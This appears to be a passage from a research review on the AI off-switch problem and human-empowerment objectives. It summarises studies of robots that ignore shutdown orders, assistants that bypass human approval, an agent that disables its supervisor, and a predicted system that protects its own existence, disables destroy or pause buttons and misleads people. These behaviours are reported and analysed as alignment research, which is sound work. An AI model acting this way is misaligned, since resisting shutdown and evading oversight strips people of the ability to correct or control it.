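The slope is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with U. For lightning the slope is zero, so only the loss remains. The formula also shows why an ordinary MDP agent gains nothing from an off switch. Such an agent can replace its uncertainty about the reward with an average only because it cannot learn more about the reward.

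### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U. In the example, deferring is then worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e. This is more than the 0.2 from acting if e is below 0.4.

That allowance is generous, but it depends on the example. Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit when it is, and let L be the probability that it is bad times its average harm when it is. Acting is worth G − L and deferring is worth G(1 − e) − Le. If G is larger than L, the robot should defer only if e is below L/(G + L). A robot that expects little harm from acting should therefore defer only to a human who very rarely makes mistakes.

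Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which asking a human first is worthwhile only if the chance of a misleading answer is below about 1.2%. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises this to 40.5 if her answer is reliable. But Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, the expected value of asking falls to about 39.7, so Rob should book without asking.

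As Neth points out, Rob doesn't object to hearing Alice's answer, but deferring also means obeying it. If Rob could listen and then decide for himself, listening would be worth 40, because he would book the hotel whatever she said.

A robot may be right to overrule an unreliable human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, and Neth accepts this for a robot with reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify human values correctly. If humans make mistakes, the robot's deference depends on its prior beliefs about those values, and these beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. I think this is the most serious problem for the proposal.

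Making the robot less sure of itself would help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value even as it defers more, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty disables the switch if the human is not fully rational.

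Neth also doubts that AI systems would always want to learn. Good's theorem on free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a sensible AI system would allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly.

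### Robots with a faulty model

The robot may also be mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

A faulty robot always takes the risky route because that route looks better to it in both cases. It assumes the human is well informed and calculates that no well-informed human would order the safe route, so it treats such an order as a mistake. The disaster happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Everything else adds at most 1.45, so people would be better off without the robot.

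Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot ignores the order to shut down too. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe route and press the button if the robot disobeys. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot finds a route that avoids the place where the button works.

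Carey considers compensating the robot for being shut down with as much reward as it would have earned otherwise. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button gives it slightly less reward than going near it, and avoids the button if doing so gives it even slightly more. He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the robot's whole model of human values being right.

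An agent with its own rewards has even less reason to keep its supervisor. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), an AI "child" can disable a "mother" whose interventions interrupt its rewards. In the training world, the child gets more reward by disabling her if serving her requests yields less than about 82% of what it earns for itself at each step. The mother's behaviour is fixed in this simulation, so she cannot anticipate being disabled and offer better terms.

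### When both sides have private knowledge

The original game assumes the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human and a shared payoff.

In the main example, a human wants an AI assistant to run code that deletes files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

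| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The assistant bypasses the switch because it knows, and the human doesn't, that the legacy code can do little harm.

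Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

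Letting the assistant send messages doesn't reliably fix this. If it can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always defer. But Garber and colleagues construct cases where adding one message to a limited vocabulary makes the assistant switch from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Whether the human is a player also matters here. If the assistant defers only when the code is modern, she can infer that it is modern from being asked, provided she understands the assistant's policy. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores this clue, and her policy could be treated as part of the environment. Giving her more information can still make the assistant defer to her less, and it can now lower the payoff as well, which gives the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

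In these examples, bypassing the human benefits her because the assistant's goals match hers. The danger comes from combining these examples with Carey's. A designer who trains for the best results may get an assistant that often acts without asking, and will notice the lack of a working off switch only when the assistant turns out to be faulty.

### Human power as the objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. They do this to try to avoid relying on what the system believes about people's actual goals.

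A goal, in their model, is a set of states that a person might want to reach. Write V(s, g) for the probability that the person reaches goal g from state s if she tries. Her power, in bits, is

W(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of V(s, g)^ζ.

If she can reach any one of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k, so two options give 1 bit and four give 2. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favors reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose ζ = 2 and she can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes. She can reach each of the four outcomes with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and her power is 0 bits.

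The person here follows habit some of the time and otherwise chooses among her options with some error, picking better ones more often, whereas POWER assumes perfect play. She also has fixed beliefs about how other people behave, which may come from social norms and may be wrong. The AI system uses this model to predict what she would do to pursue each goal, then uses its own predictions about everyone else to work out how often she would succeed.

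The person also plans as if the AI system will take the worst action that it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham admit that this is unrealistic, but they assume it to give the system a reason to make commitments. Suppose a machine has two unlabelled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. A person who expects the worst from either button presses one at random and gets the drink she wants half the time, so her power is log₂(2 × 1/4), or −1 bit. If the machine commits itself by labelling the buttons, her power rises to 1 bit, and the machine needs no information about which drink she wants.

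The model therefore combines two approaches that earlier sections treated separately. The person plans for the worst case, as in a guaranteed value, and the system then scores her plan against what the system will actually do, as with the frozen human in the gridworlds. Heitzig and Potham chose this design partly because it lets the system work out human behaviour before choosing its own policy, which avoids the problem of multiple equilibria.

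*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) takes the model of human behaviour as given. In that model, people adapt to the AI system's past actions but do not play a best response to its policy, which they can't see. The model can include a person who unplugs the system because she fears what it will do next, but only if the modeller has written that fear into her policy.

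### Combining people

When there are several people, the AI system has to weigh one person's power against another's. In the 2025 version, it minimises a quantity that grows with the sum of 1/2^W over all of them, where 2^W is a person's effective number of options.

Suppose two people have four options each, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If one of them loses two options, that person alone contributes 1/2, and the sum stays above its old value no matter how many options the other gains. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula so that nobody's last binary choice could be traded away to benefit someone who already has at least that much choice. They add another adjustment to discourage sacrificing power at one time for power at another.

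The 2026 paper derives much of the formula from axioms. One questionable axiom is that moving a given amount of success probability from a harder goal to an easier one increases a person's power. With ζ = 2, someone who is certain to reach one goal and has no chance at another has more power than someone with an even chance of reaching each. A system with this objective may therefore prefer to make people's existing options more reliable rather than open up new, uncertain ones.

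### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the incentives in several simple situations. Offering people more options can reduce their power, because they make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If each option serves a different goal, the number of options that gives a person the most power is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. Six options give the person 1.09 bits of power, while twenty give only 0.65.

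The system would also ask for confirmation before obeying some commands, since this catches errors. Asking before an irreversible step also leaves the person free to choose for longer. In one case, where the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the system asks twice and then obeys. It would usually divide resources equally and follow social norms.

Some other predictions are less reassuring. The system would protect its own existence, because people would lose a useful helper if it were destroyed. If it has a pause button and a destroy button, it generally leaves only the pause button working. It enables the destroy button only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it, and it may disable even the pause button if it considers itself very helpful.

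This differs from the off-switch game, where the robot treats a press as evidence that its action was bad. Here the system values the button only as one of the person's options, and weighs that option against the help she would lose by using it. The system is therefore most likely to remove the button when it expects people to want the button, which makes the button a poor safety device if the system's estimate of its own helpfulness might be wrong.

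The system might also mislead people about each other, since false beliefs could leave them better able to reach their goals when mutual distrust would lead to a bad result for everyone. The system might gain power over people without aiming to, for example by doing research and sharing results that only it can use. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalties for some of these effects and call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

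A test of the objective used a small gridworld with one robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. Because there was only one human, the test did not evaluate the formula for combining values across people.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

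An older measure, empowerment, is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions could carry about the state that follows. If each of k actions leads to a different outcome, empowerment is log₂ k, the same as in Heitzig and Potham's measure. But empowerment doesn't allow for human error, so twenty options always count for more than six. It also assigns a full bit to a choice between two coin tosses, because knowing which coin the person chose narrows four possible outcomes to two.

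Yang and colleagues, whose AI assistants often disempowered a bystander, measure empowerment by the information a person's actions actually carry instead of the most they could carry. By this measure, someone who always takes the same route has no empowerment, even if many other routes are open. A fall in measured empowerment can therefore mean that people have fewer options or that their behaviour has become more predictable.

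Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving her colleagues unable to arrange their own work. This can happen without the assistant intending it, because it may treat the colleagues' lost flexibility as part of the environment. They prove that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough to outweigh any gains the bystander makes elsewhere.

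In the gridworld, assistants disempowered the bystander in several ways besides the freezing. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box because the user never needed to go there. This second case counts as disempowerment only relative to an assistant that moves at random, which would sometimes shift the box by accident. The bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant at all.

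Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant trained to maximise only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts they generated. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

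A plain sum also permits trades that Heitzig and Potham's formula forbids. If two people have 2 bits each, reducing one to 0 and raising the other to 5 increases the sum from 4 to 5. The formula would reject this trade however much the second person gained. But either objective protects a bystander only if the designers' model includes that person and a reasonable account of what they can do.
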